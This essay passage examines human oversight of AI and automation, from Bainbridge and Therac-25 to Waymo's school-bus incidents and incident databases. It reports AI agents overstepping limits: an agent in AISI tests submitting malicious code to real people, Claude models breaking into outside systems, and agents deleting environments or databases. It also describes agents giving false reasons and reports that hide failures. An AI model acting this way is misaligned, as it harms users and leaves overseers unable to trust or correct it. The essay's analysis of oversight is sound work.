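AISI found no real-world harm but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. No technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent. The institute is now tightening its controls on internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time. Its remarks support keeping the maintainer but also suggest that nobody should rely on the maintainer alone.

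Some runs had a faulty task description that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI also can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since called the behaviour severe. The test conditions and the agent's beliefs matter for judging how likely an agent is to do this again, but not for judging the maintainer's decision, because the code was malicious whatever the agent believed.

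What the case shows about reviewers in general is less clear. Without Demir's warning, the maintainer might have approved the code, and Demir could easily have been looking at something else that day. Government reports leave out most maintainers who reject bad code, so those successes go unrecorded, but the reports also leave out maintainers who approve bad code that nobody discovers.

Failures of oversight can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases where its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and disclosed three in July. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. So we can't assume that oversight worked whenever no incident was recorded.

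### What doctors say

The American Medical Association (AMA) insists that AI can't replace physicians. It published its framework with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026. Owens reports that the two groups expect technology to change individual tasks but not the physician's lasting responsibilities, which include human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology. Whyte, the AMA's head, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

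Most people probably wouldn't, but Emanuel and his co-authors don't propose it. Their five tasks are all cognitive, and an emergency room also needs people who can examine a patient and act quickly. The framework's list of responsibilities is more useful, because it includes things that a test of diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure. But it doesn't show whether a physician who overrules the AI on a prescription is usually right.

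EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, in which 99% of respondents said physicians should have final authority over recommendations made with AI. None thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight, and 92% said AI's greatest value was in cutting administrative work rather than making clinical decisions.

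A survey like this can show what doctors would accept, which matters because a hospital would struggle to introduce autonomous care that its doctors opposed. But it can't establish whether their overrides help patients, because a doctor who wrongly overrules the AI usually believes the override was right. Doctors also have their authority, and perhaps their income, at stake.

Many physicians may have little experience of the AI use in dispute. In a March survey by the AMA, 39% of physicians who used AI used it to summarise research or standards of care, and 30% used it to create treatment plans. Only 17% reported using it to help with diagnosis.

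### Catching errors while adding others

Even if all this evidence is right, reviewers could still spoil more outputs than they correct, as Emanuel argues. Stories about reviewers catching bad outputs can't rule this out, because they omit the correct outputs that the same reviewers rejected. A maintainer who rejected every contribution from strangers would also have blocked the malicious code in July, along with a lot of useful work.

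The studies in which AI alone beat doctors who had access to it are consistent with this objection. But BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cautions that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI. It calls for studies in live clinical settings, where a doctor's extra knowledge could affect the results.

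How much the objection matters also depends on how much harm a wrong override does. If a maintainer rejects a good change, the project usually loses some time, but if they approve malicious code, it could harm everyone who installs the software. The maintainer's review can therefore be worthwhile even with many needless rejections for each attack stopped. A doctor who replaces the right drug with the wrong one may do as much harm as an AI that recommends the wrong drug, so it would take far fewer needless overrides to cancel out the benefit of the doctor's review.

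## The case that the job, not the reviewer, is at fault

Emanuel and the American Medical Association disagree about how well reviewers perform, but both mostly attribute performance to the reviewer's ability. A reviewer's catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs they correct, also depends on how much time they have, what they can see, and how often they still do the work themselves. Several researchers think organisations give people a job that almost nobody could do and then blame them for failing at it.

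### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to operators when engineers automate an industrial plant.

The engineers believe operators are unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operators keep whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The easy parts of the job disappear, and the operators are left mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

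Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

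Taking over from the machine is even harder. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a novice. The operator also doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an emergency has no time for that. And operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

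Finally, Bainbridge calls checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is deciding well. The computer works faster and weighs more factors, so the operator can't check its reasoning as it goes. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the engineers thought inadequate.

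Emanuel could accept nearly all of this, and the last step is close to his own argument. But Bainbridge mostly recommends investing more in the operator. She suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if managers reject that idea. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job. For failures that unfold within seconds, however, she wants a reliable automatic response rather than relying on the operator. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the plant.

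Her operators were on the loop, whereas someone who approves loans makes a decision every few minutes, so the half-hour limit doesn't transfer directly. It becomes more relevant as the AI improves, because a loan officer who sees one bad recommendation a month is also waiting for something that almost never happens. The Polish colonoscopy study, despite the weaknesses already described, gives some support to the point about lost practice. The "impossible task" doesn't describe every reviewer's job, because a reviewer who has information the machine lacks, like the pilot who overhears the cabin crew, can check the machine's decision against it.

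### The moral crumple zone

Bainbridge explains why operators fail, but says little about who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that blame tends to fall on the person nearest the failure, even if they had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

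She develops the idea from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and a valve opened to release pressure. The valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge for the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

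Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission criticised the way the plant was run, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she objects to blaming only them, because managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

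The accident fits Emanuel's argument about as well as it fits Elish's. The journalist Mike Gray said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. They overrode an automatic system that was right, as Emanuel fears doctors will, and Elish's account explains why. An engineer who accepted both points could install a better gauge or stop operators from switching off the pumps, but the accident alone doesn't show which would work better.

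Her other case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where removing the operators would have been harder. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which needs those readings, handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, which pilots monitor more than they fly.

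According to Elish, the certification rules partly explain why the pilots were blamed. The rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Flight 447's autopilot did so, and the pilots were therefore the only part of the system that could officially have failed. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

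Elish says that highly automated aircraft have made air travel much safer overall. Her argument is about how people divide the blame for the accidents that remain.

### Therac-25 and the "proceed" key

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

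When the machine detected a fault, it either suspended the treatment, in which case the operator had to reset everything, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press P, for "proceed", to continue the treatment with the same settings. The error messages were cryptic, such as "Malfunction 54", and there could be as many as 40 interruptions in a day. A pause usually meant that the patient had received too little radiation. Operators reasonably came to treat the messages as a nuisance and pressed the key.

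This habit became dangerous when the display was wrong. As Elish describes the accidents, a technician quickly typed an incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation while indicating that it hadn't delivered the dose, and the technician then gave the patient more radiation.

Operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so before installing the first machine the manufacturer changed the design to let them copy some of the data by pressing the return key. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, this change played a part in several accidents. The operators wanted to work faster, as most people would, but it was the manufacturer's job to make sure the quicker method was safe.

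A more careful Therac-25 operator would not have helped much. They could have refused to press P until an engineer had inspected the machine, but doing that 40 times a day would have closed the clinic. The message also did not show which interruption was dangerous. Brandwine's emergency-room staff, who stop responding after weeks of false alarms, can at least look at the patient. The Therac-25 operator's main evidence that something was wrong was a patient's report of pain.

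A summary of Leveson and Turner's paper attributes the overdoses mainly to software errors and the manufacturer's poor engineering practice, though operators also made mistakes. *Medical Devices*, a later account by Leveson, adds that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the company developed and tested the software is incomplete.

In February 1987 the Therac-25's manufacturer announced changes that included a circuit to stop the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as an independent safeguard against both hardware failures and software errors. It worked whether or not the operator was paying attention. The Therac-25 is strong evidence that a badly designed job can make almost any reviewer fail, but it doesn't support relying on reviewers, because the manufacturer made patients safer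 by no longer depending on the operator to spot an overdose.

### Laws that assume people can oversee

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring an official to oversee them. Ben Green (2021), a public policy scholar, surveyed 41 such policies and found that nobody had properly examined their assumption that people can do the overseeing. He argues that the evidence suggests people mostly can't. Such policies then cause harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use, and by letting the agency and the software's vendor blame the official when something goes wrong.

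Suppose a welfare office wants software to flag possible fraud, with caseworkers checking each flag. Under Green's proposal, the office would first have to justify using the software at all and produce evidence that this kind of checking works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the office could go ahead only with approval. Under most existing policies, the office can simply appoint the caseworkers.

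The proposal is easier to defend than the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green accepts that staff in some agencies did override the algorithm's errors, and that whether better forms of oversight could work is an open empirical question. The evidence is enough to doubt an untested reviewer and ask for a test, but not to conclude that every reviewer will fail. Green's argument also doesn't lead to Emanuel's remedy. If the welfare office couldn't show that its caseworkers caught mistakes, it would have to justify using the software without them before it could dismiss them and let the software decide.

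The EU's AI Act asks for more than an official's signature. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
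- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive that rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using a high-risk system to give its overseers training, authority and support.

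These rules put much of the responsibility on designers and employers, as Bainbridge would want. But they list what overseers must be able to do without setting a minimum number of errors they must catch. A regulator could read "effectively" as a demand for evidence, or could accept a well-labelled stop button as sufficient. Awareness of automation bias may be a particularly weak safeguard, since it didn't protect the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistan trial.

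No one will be able to see how the rules work in practice for some time. They were due to apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities.

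### What AI agents keep from their overseers

AI agents make the overseer's job harder because they quickly carry out many steps, any of which could do damage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current designs tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost none of the means to do it.

An agent produces many plans, reasoning steps and commands, spread across components that can change or disappear. A user may be unable to find out even why it chose one tool over another. The agent's explanation may not help, because agents sometimes give reasons that didn't drive their actions, or write reports that conceal a failure. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder may see a neat summary and never learn that it deleted the wrong file. Mitchell and colleagues say that human review means something only if the person "can independently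 see into the loop".

The user is also trying to get their own work done, and the agent keeps interrupting to ask for permission, which wears down their attention as Brandwine described. The Therac-25 had the same problem, although an agent's user chose the task and may know what a sensible request looks like.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make users think at the points where it matters. An agent could ask for the user's own view before showing its recommendation, or offer several options before an action with serious consequences. They also want developers to spare users pointless approvals by limiting what the agent may do alone, letting software check whatever needs no judgement, and grouping related steps into one change that a person can read. Developers could plant known errors in the agent's work to test whether users are still paying attention, and compare the agent's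 summaries with the raw record of its actions to find false statements.

Mitchell and colleagues also ask employers to provide breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly work without AI, and avoid appointing a reviewer who benefits when the output is approved. They acknowledge that some of their proposals have drawbacks. Users may dislike an interface that slows them down, and tracking how carefully employees review is a form of workplace surveillance.

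Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened.

This position paper reports no new experiment, and its strongest claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", goes beyond the evidence. That evidence includes developers' own reports of boredom and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is a different task from supervising an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, says that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Experiments that compare different ways of arranging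 review are needed to show whether the proposed changes would help reviewers catch a larger share of errors.

### Negligence, and what would refute the argument

Somebody designed every job, so a determined critic can trace any failure to a design decision. The critic can blame the design for giving the reviewer too little information or too much. Used this way, the argument can't be disproved, and it can excuse careless reviewers.

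The 2018 crash in Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, is hard to blame on the job alone. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. But the safety driver was looking down shortly before the impact, and police said she had been streaming a television show. Elish reasonably asks whether Uber should have expected anyone to watch a road for hours and then react in an instant. Even if Uber is to blame for a job that made it hard to stay alert, the driver can still be at fault for watching television.

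The main writers on this side don't deny that individuals can be at fault. Elish says the operators' actions at Three Mile Island undoubtedly contributed to the accident, and Green accepts that Detroit police could have investigated better in a case where they relied on face-recognition software. These writers give less guidance on how to tell a careless reviewer from one with an impossible job.

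One way to judge whether the job or the reviewer is at fault is to ask what other qualified people would have done with the same screen, workload and time. If most of them would have made the same mistake, replacing the reviewer won't help. If hardly any would have, the reviewer is partly to blame, even if the design was poor. The Therac-25 operators pass this test. The Uber driver probably doesn't, if the police were right that the driver was watching a television show. The same question applies to the Amazon engineer who followed an AI agent's bad advice.

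Elish also allows for cases that don't fit her theory, such as the Therac-25, where the press blamed the machine. She explains this partly by the months of inquiry that came before the publicity. She expects operators to get the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. Researchers could test this by comparing early coverage of many accidents with what investigators later found. If early reports blamed operators no more often than the full investigations did, her expectation would be wrong.

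The broader claim, that the job matters more than the person, can also be tested. It would count heavily against the claim if employers gave reviewers enough time, independent information and regular practice, and their catch rate stayed the same. Large and lasting differences between reviewers doing the same job on similar cases would also count against it, because employers could then get better results by choosing better people. Bainbridge's account of lost practice would be hard to defend if people who had relied on software for years could still work just as well without it. And if reviewers with good working conditions still spoiled more outputs than they corrected, the case for removing them would be much stronger.

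Counting accidents that investigators attribute to bad design won't settle whether the job or the reviewer is at fault. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that people who had collected figures on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them because the figures were so hard to interpret.

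## Who is blamed for a failure and what caused it

Error attribution means naming a source for a failure after the event, as when a company says that an engineer caused an outage. Causal responsibility is the difference that a person or component made to the outcome, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The two can easily differ, as when a bank blames a clerk for approving a fraudulent payment that its software would have sent anyway.

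### The "but for" test

Courts often test for causal responsibility by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. Suppose hospital software orders ten times the right dose of a drug, a pharmacist approves the order and a nurse gives the injection. The patient would have been fine if the software had ordered the right dose, the pharmacist had rejected the order or the nurse had questioned it, so all three count as causes under this test. So does the manager who gave the pharmacist 300 orders to check that morning, if a less hurried pharmacist would have spotted the mistake.

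Several factors can pass the test for the same failure, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. A hospital with 50 overdoses like this one could truthfully report that software caused all 50 and that pharmacists caused all 50. Someone who wanted to replace the pharmacists could quote the second figure, and the pharmacists' union could quote the first. Neither figure helps predict how many overdoses there would be without pharmacists.

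A hospital asking whether a pharmacist caused a medication error can compare what happened with what would have happened if the pharmacist had done the job properly, or if no pharmacist had checked the order. A pharmacist who approves a wrong dose is a cause under the first comparison but not the second, because the order would have gone through without them. A pharmacist who changes a right dose to a wrong one is a cause under both. The first comparison helps a hospital decide whom to retrain, but anyone who wants to remove reviewers needs the second. If a nurse skipped a check because the pharmacist had already approved the order, though, the pharmacist's presence did some harm.

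The test also counts too many things as causes. The patient wouldn't have had the overdose if nobody had built the hospital, but no one would call the builders responsible. The test can miss causes too. Suppose a payment needs approval from only one of two managers, and both approve a fraudulent one. Neither approval passes the test, because the other was enough to release the money, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither manager contributed. Blame also depends on what people knew and what they could reasonably have done, which the test doesn't cover. The test works best for judging whether a specific change that somebody could have made would have prevented the failure.

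People tend to blame whoever acted last, partly because everything else was already in place. The software had produced its order and the pharmacy was as busy as usual, so the approval seems to have made the difference. Records also show who approved the order and when, whereas managers may have cut the pharmacy's staff two years earlier, at a meeting that nobody connects with the patient. The organisation that gives the first account of a failure may also prefer to blame an employee rather than its own product or budget, which is one way a person ends up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

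*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a scheme from aviation that classifies the causes of an incident at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led up to it, the supervision, and the organisation. For the overdose, an investigator could record the pharmacist's approval at the first level, the 300 orders at the second and the staff cuts at the fourth, without having to choose one as the cause.

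### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

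The Waymo's software sent a remote operator in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car went by, the operator answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but nobody crashed.

The operator's answer was wrong, and if the operator had said yes, the car would presumably have waited. The answer therefore passes the "but for" test, but so do several other things. One is the software's failure to recognise with confidence the flashing lights on the bus in front of it. If it had recognised them, it would not have needed to query the operator.

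Waymo's system also allowed a single wrong word from an operator to release the car. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office questioned seven driverless-vehicle companies about remote assistance. It reports that all seven claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice from an operator. The office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on that claim, and this seems right. The operator's mistake would have been harmless if Waymo's software had overruled it.

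Waymo also chose to have the car on the road at that hour. In a letter of 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, the city's school district, Austin ISD, demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed its software. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). If Waymo had agreed and kept its cars off the road during those hours until the problem was really solved, the car would not have met the bus at 7:55. The safety engineer Philip Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have taken less drastic measures, by putting safety drivers in its cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from school buses.

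The other motorists may belong on the list too. Shepardson reports that the car sent its question because they passed the bus. The NTSB gives the same order of events but doesn't say that one led to the other.

None of this excuses the operator, but it's too early to say how careless they were. The NTSB has not said what the operator could see, how long they had to answer or how many other cars they were helping. Most people would have answered correctly if the video clearly showed flashing lights, but many might not have if it was blurred and taken from the wrong angle.

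What the car would have done with no operator to ask matters more for the wider dispute. The operator's mistake made things worse if the car would have waited until the bus pulled in its stop arms, but made no difference if the car would have given up waiting and driven on. The NTSB doesn't say which would have happened, or how often operators correctly tell Waymo's cars to stay put.

Two days after the NTSB released its account, a trade magazine covered it under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the agency had not yet established the probable cause, as the article itself reports. Koopman expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the start of the investigation, and points out that the NTSB often addresses recommendations to several parties after one mishap, such as the manufacturer, the regulator and the fleet's operator.

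### The earlier passings and the recall

Waymo's account of earlier incidents suggests that remote operators were not its main problem with school buses. Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passings by 20 November 2025. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the passings it covers to something quite different from remote operators.

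Waymo programs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo first saw this on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. The company knows of 12 citations connected with the fault, the last on 14 November.

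The recall report doesn't mention remote operators, which is some evidence that they weren't involved in those passings. It isn't proof, because a recall report describes a product defect, and an operator's wrong answer might not count as one. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the road-safety regulator NHTSA asked Waymo whether the software or remote assistance decides that a car may pass a stopped bus. It also asked when the car had called for help in each incident, and requested video of any remote involvement. Waymo's answers would probably settle whether operators were involved, but they don't seem to be public.

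Waymo says it installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The school district complained that five of the 19 illegal school bus passings it had counted came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured it that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, since Waymo was updating the fleet in stages. The staged update can't explain the later passings. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

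In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus passings NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused these later passings. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency is keeping the total number of passings confidential. Waymo says its cars now behave much better around school buses and that it has had no citations since March.

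The public evidence includes one passing after a documented operator error, at least a dozen that Waymo attributes to software, and an unknown number that nobody has explained. The fix may have changed these proportions, because a car that no longer drives off by itself may refer the decision to an operator instead. Operators would then be responsible for a larger share of the passings even if the total fell. A rising share of human error can therefore be a sign that the software has improved, and it is weak evidence about whether operators are getting worse.

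Austin may also look unusually bad because its buses carry cameras that record the cars passing them. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see a Waymo pass a bus.

### Amazon's "user error"

Amazon and the *Financial Times* gave different accounts of an AWS outage in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to one AWS system. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the paper that the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

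Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls instead. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and only in one of 39 regions. It also said no customers had asked about the interruption, and it called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened, but in a different part of Amazon.

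The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. An agent can delete something only if its permissions allow it, and loose permissions do no damage until somebody or something uses them. If both accounts are accurate, the agent's choice and the faulty permissions both pass the "but for" test, because the outage required both. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands by hand. It could have, but an engineer with the same excessive permissions might well have repaired the system without deleting it.

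Amazon also has a reason to prefer its explanation, since it sells AI coding tools. The newspaper's sources are anonymous and may have had grievances. But Amazon didn't describe what Kiro did in its reply, which makes the report hard to dismiss.

Neither version involves a reviewer who approved a bad change. In the newspaper's account, nobody was reviewing, which would explain why Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

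In the March 2026 incident on Amazon's retail site, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated wiki, but Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI". Whether that is true depends on what the engineer would have done without the agent. They might have gone straight to the wiki and made the same mistake, in which case the AI made no difference. If they would have noticed that the page was old, or asked a colleague, the AI's advice was one of the causes.

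The outdated page, the engineer's decision and the lack of a barrier to stop the damage spreading probably pass the test too. Removing the engineer would not obviously have helped, because an agent allowed to act on its own advice would have made the same change with nobody to question it.

Accounts differ on how many of that week's failures involved AI. Roytburg writes that the site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The *Financial Times*, which saw two versions of an internal document, reports that the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months, and that somebody removed the phrase before managers met to discuss the document. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. Whoever removed the phrase may have been covering up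 a cause or correcting a mistake.

People sometimes blame themselves in a similar way. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website when it erased the live site and a database with years of course data. Because of a small set-up mistake on his new laptop, the agent misidentified what was safe to delete. In Nolan (2026), *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Grigorev says he hopes others will learn from his mistakes. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that, by letting it make and carry out all the changes, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. An incident database might well file this under human error, although the error he describes was taking himself out of the loop.

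### The 94% figure

The claim that drivers cause 94% of crashes comes from a survey NHTSA ran from 2005 to 2007. Its investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, which represented about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash they normally picked one "critical reason". NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2018) defines this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, and often the last failure in the chain. The investigators assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not identify it in the rest.

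NHTSA states several times in the report that the critical reason is not the cause of the crash and doesn't put anyone at fault. The method makes any other reading difficult, because a driver is nearly always the last to act before a crash. If someone takes a badly designed bend too fast, the method assigns the critical reason to the driver, not the road. It does the same when a driver falls asleep, even if an employer had scheduled a double shift.

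The 2% figure for vehicles is even less reliable, because the investigators didn't inspect the vehicles in detail. They mostly inferred faults from the outside, so they could see a bald tyre but would probably have missed a steering fault. A resident's letter on the Maine legislature's website, accompanied by a copy of the report, argues for abolishing vehicle inspections. It attributes 96% of accidents to drivers and 2% to the condition of the vehicle, using the survey to argue that vehicle faults hardly matter even though the investigators barely looked for them.

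Companies that make driverless cars have also used the figure. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, complained in Streetsblog USA's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* that after NHTSA put the figure on its web page about automated vehicles, the industry took it to mean its cars would fix the problem. NHTSA removed the figure in 2022, days after she criticised it in public. The interviewer said some safety advocates put the true percentage at 100% and others at zero, and asked Homendy what it was. She didn't give a number. She said drivers are responsible for their decisions but share that responsibility with road designers, regulators and others.

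She was right not to choose, because both extremes can be defended. Nearly every crash would have gone differently if the driver had acted differently, and many would also have gone differently on a better road. Even if 94% of crashes would not have happened but for a driver's error, removing drivers wouldn't prevent 94% of crashes, because whatever replaced them would have crashes of its own. Crash rates for driverless cars are much better evidence of how many crashes removing drivers would prevent.

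### What incident databases count as human

MIT's AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogues the dangers of AI, sorts the reports in the AI Incident Database by cause. The share of incidents it attributes to humans rather than AI rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share it attributes to AI's lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. A reader could easily take this as proof that AI is becoming reliable and people are now the weak point.

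The share of reported AI incidents that people caused on purpose rose every year, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors. Of 426 incidents with malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

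If a criminal clones a woman's voice and calls her parents to ask for money, a human causes the harm and the AI does what its user wants. No reviewer is checking the AI's output for mistakes, so removing reviewers would not prevent the crime. A surge in such cases would raise the share of incidents caused by humans without affecting how well reviewers do their job. It would also lower the share caused by unreliable AI, even if the number of those incidents stayed the same.

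Fraud probably explains much of the rise in the human share of incidents, but the tracker's written findings don't show how much. The classifier evidently doesn't attribute every deliberate misuse to humans. A page of the AI Incident Database that uses MIT's categories lists 416 incidents as intentional. Across all incidents, it attributes 281 to humans, 699 to AI and 8 to neither, so at least 127 of the intentional ones must be attributed to AI. Someone could check how far fraud drives the trend by leaving out the intentional incidents and seeing whether the human share still rises.

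Even that wouldn't isolate reviewers. Under the definition on the same page, the human label covers poor choices of training data, malicious design and improper use, with no separate label for a person who checked an output and misjudged it. If a doctor approves an AI's mistaken prescription, a classifier could reasonably attribute the harm to either the AI or the doctor. The Austin incident would be just as hard to label.

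A language model assigns the labels based on submitted reports. The MIT team says the model's labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that readers should treat the trends as indicative. The reports may be a bigger weakness than the labeling. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how aviation databases draw on long investigations by specialist teams, while AI incident databases are community efforts. A news story written the day after a failure often contains little beyond what the company said about it.

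### Failed projects

Some people who say that humans cause AI's failures are thinking of the many AI projects that come to nothing. A widely circulated figure, that more than 80% of AI projects fail, is usually attributed to RAND, an American research institute. RAND's report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry, 2024) cites the figure as an estimate by others. For the report, the researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. The most common explanation was that business leaders had misunderstood, or badly explained, the problem they wanted AI to solve.

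The second figure, from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by a group at MIT called NANDA, is that 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return from generative AI. The group used interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of some 300 public projects. It found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had tried one and 5% had put one into regular use. On that measure, the 95% includes companies that never considered such a tool as well as those that tried one and gave up.

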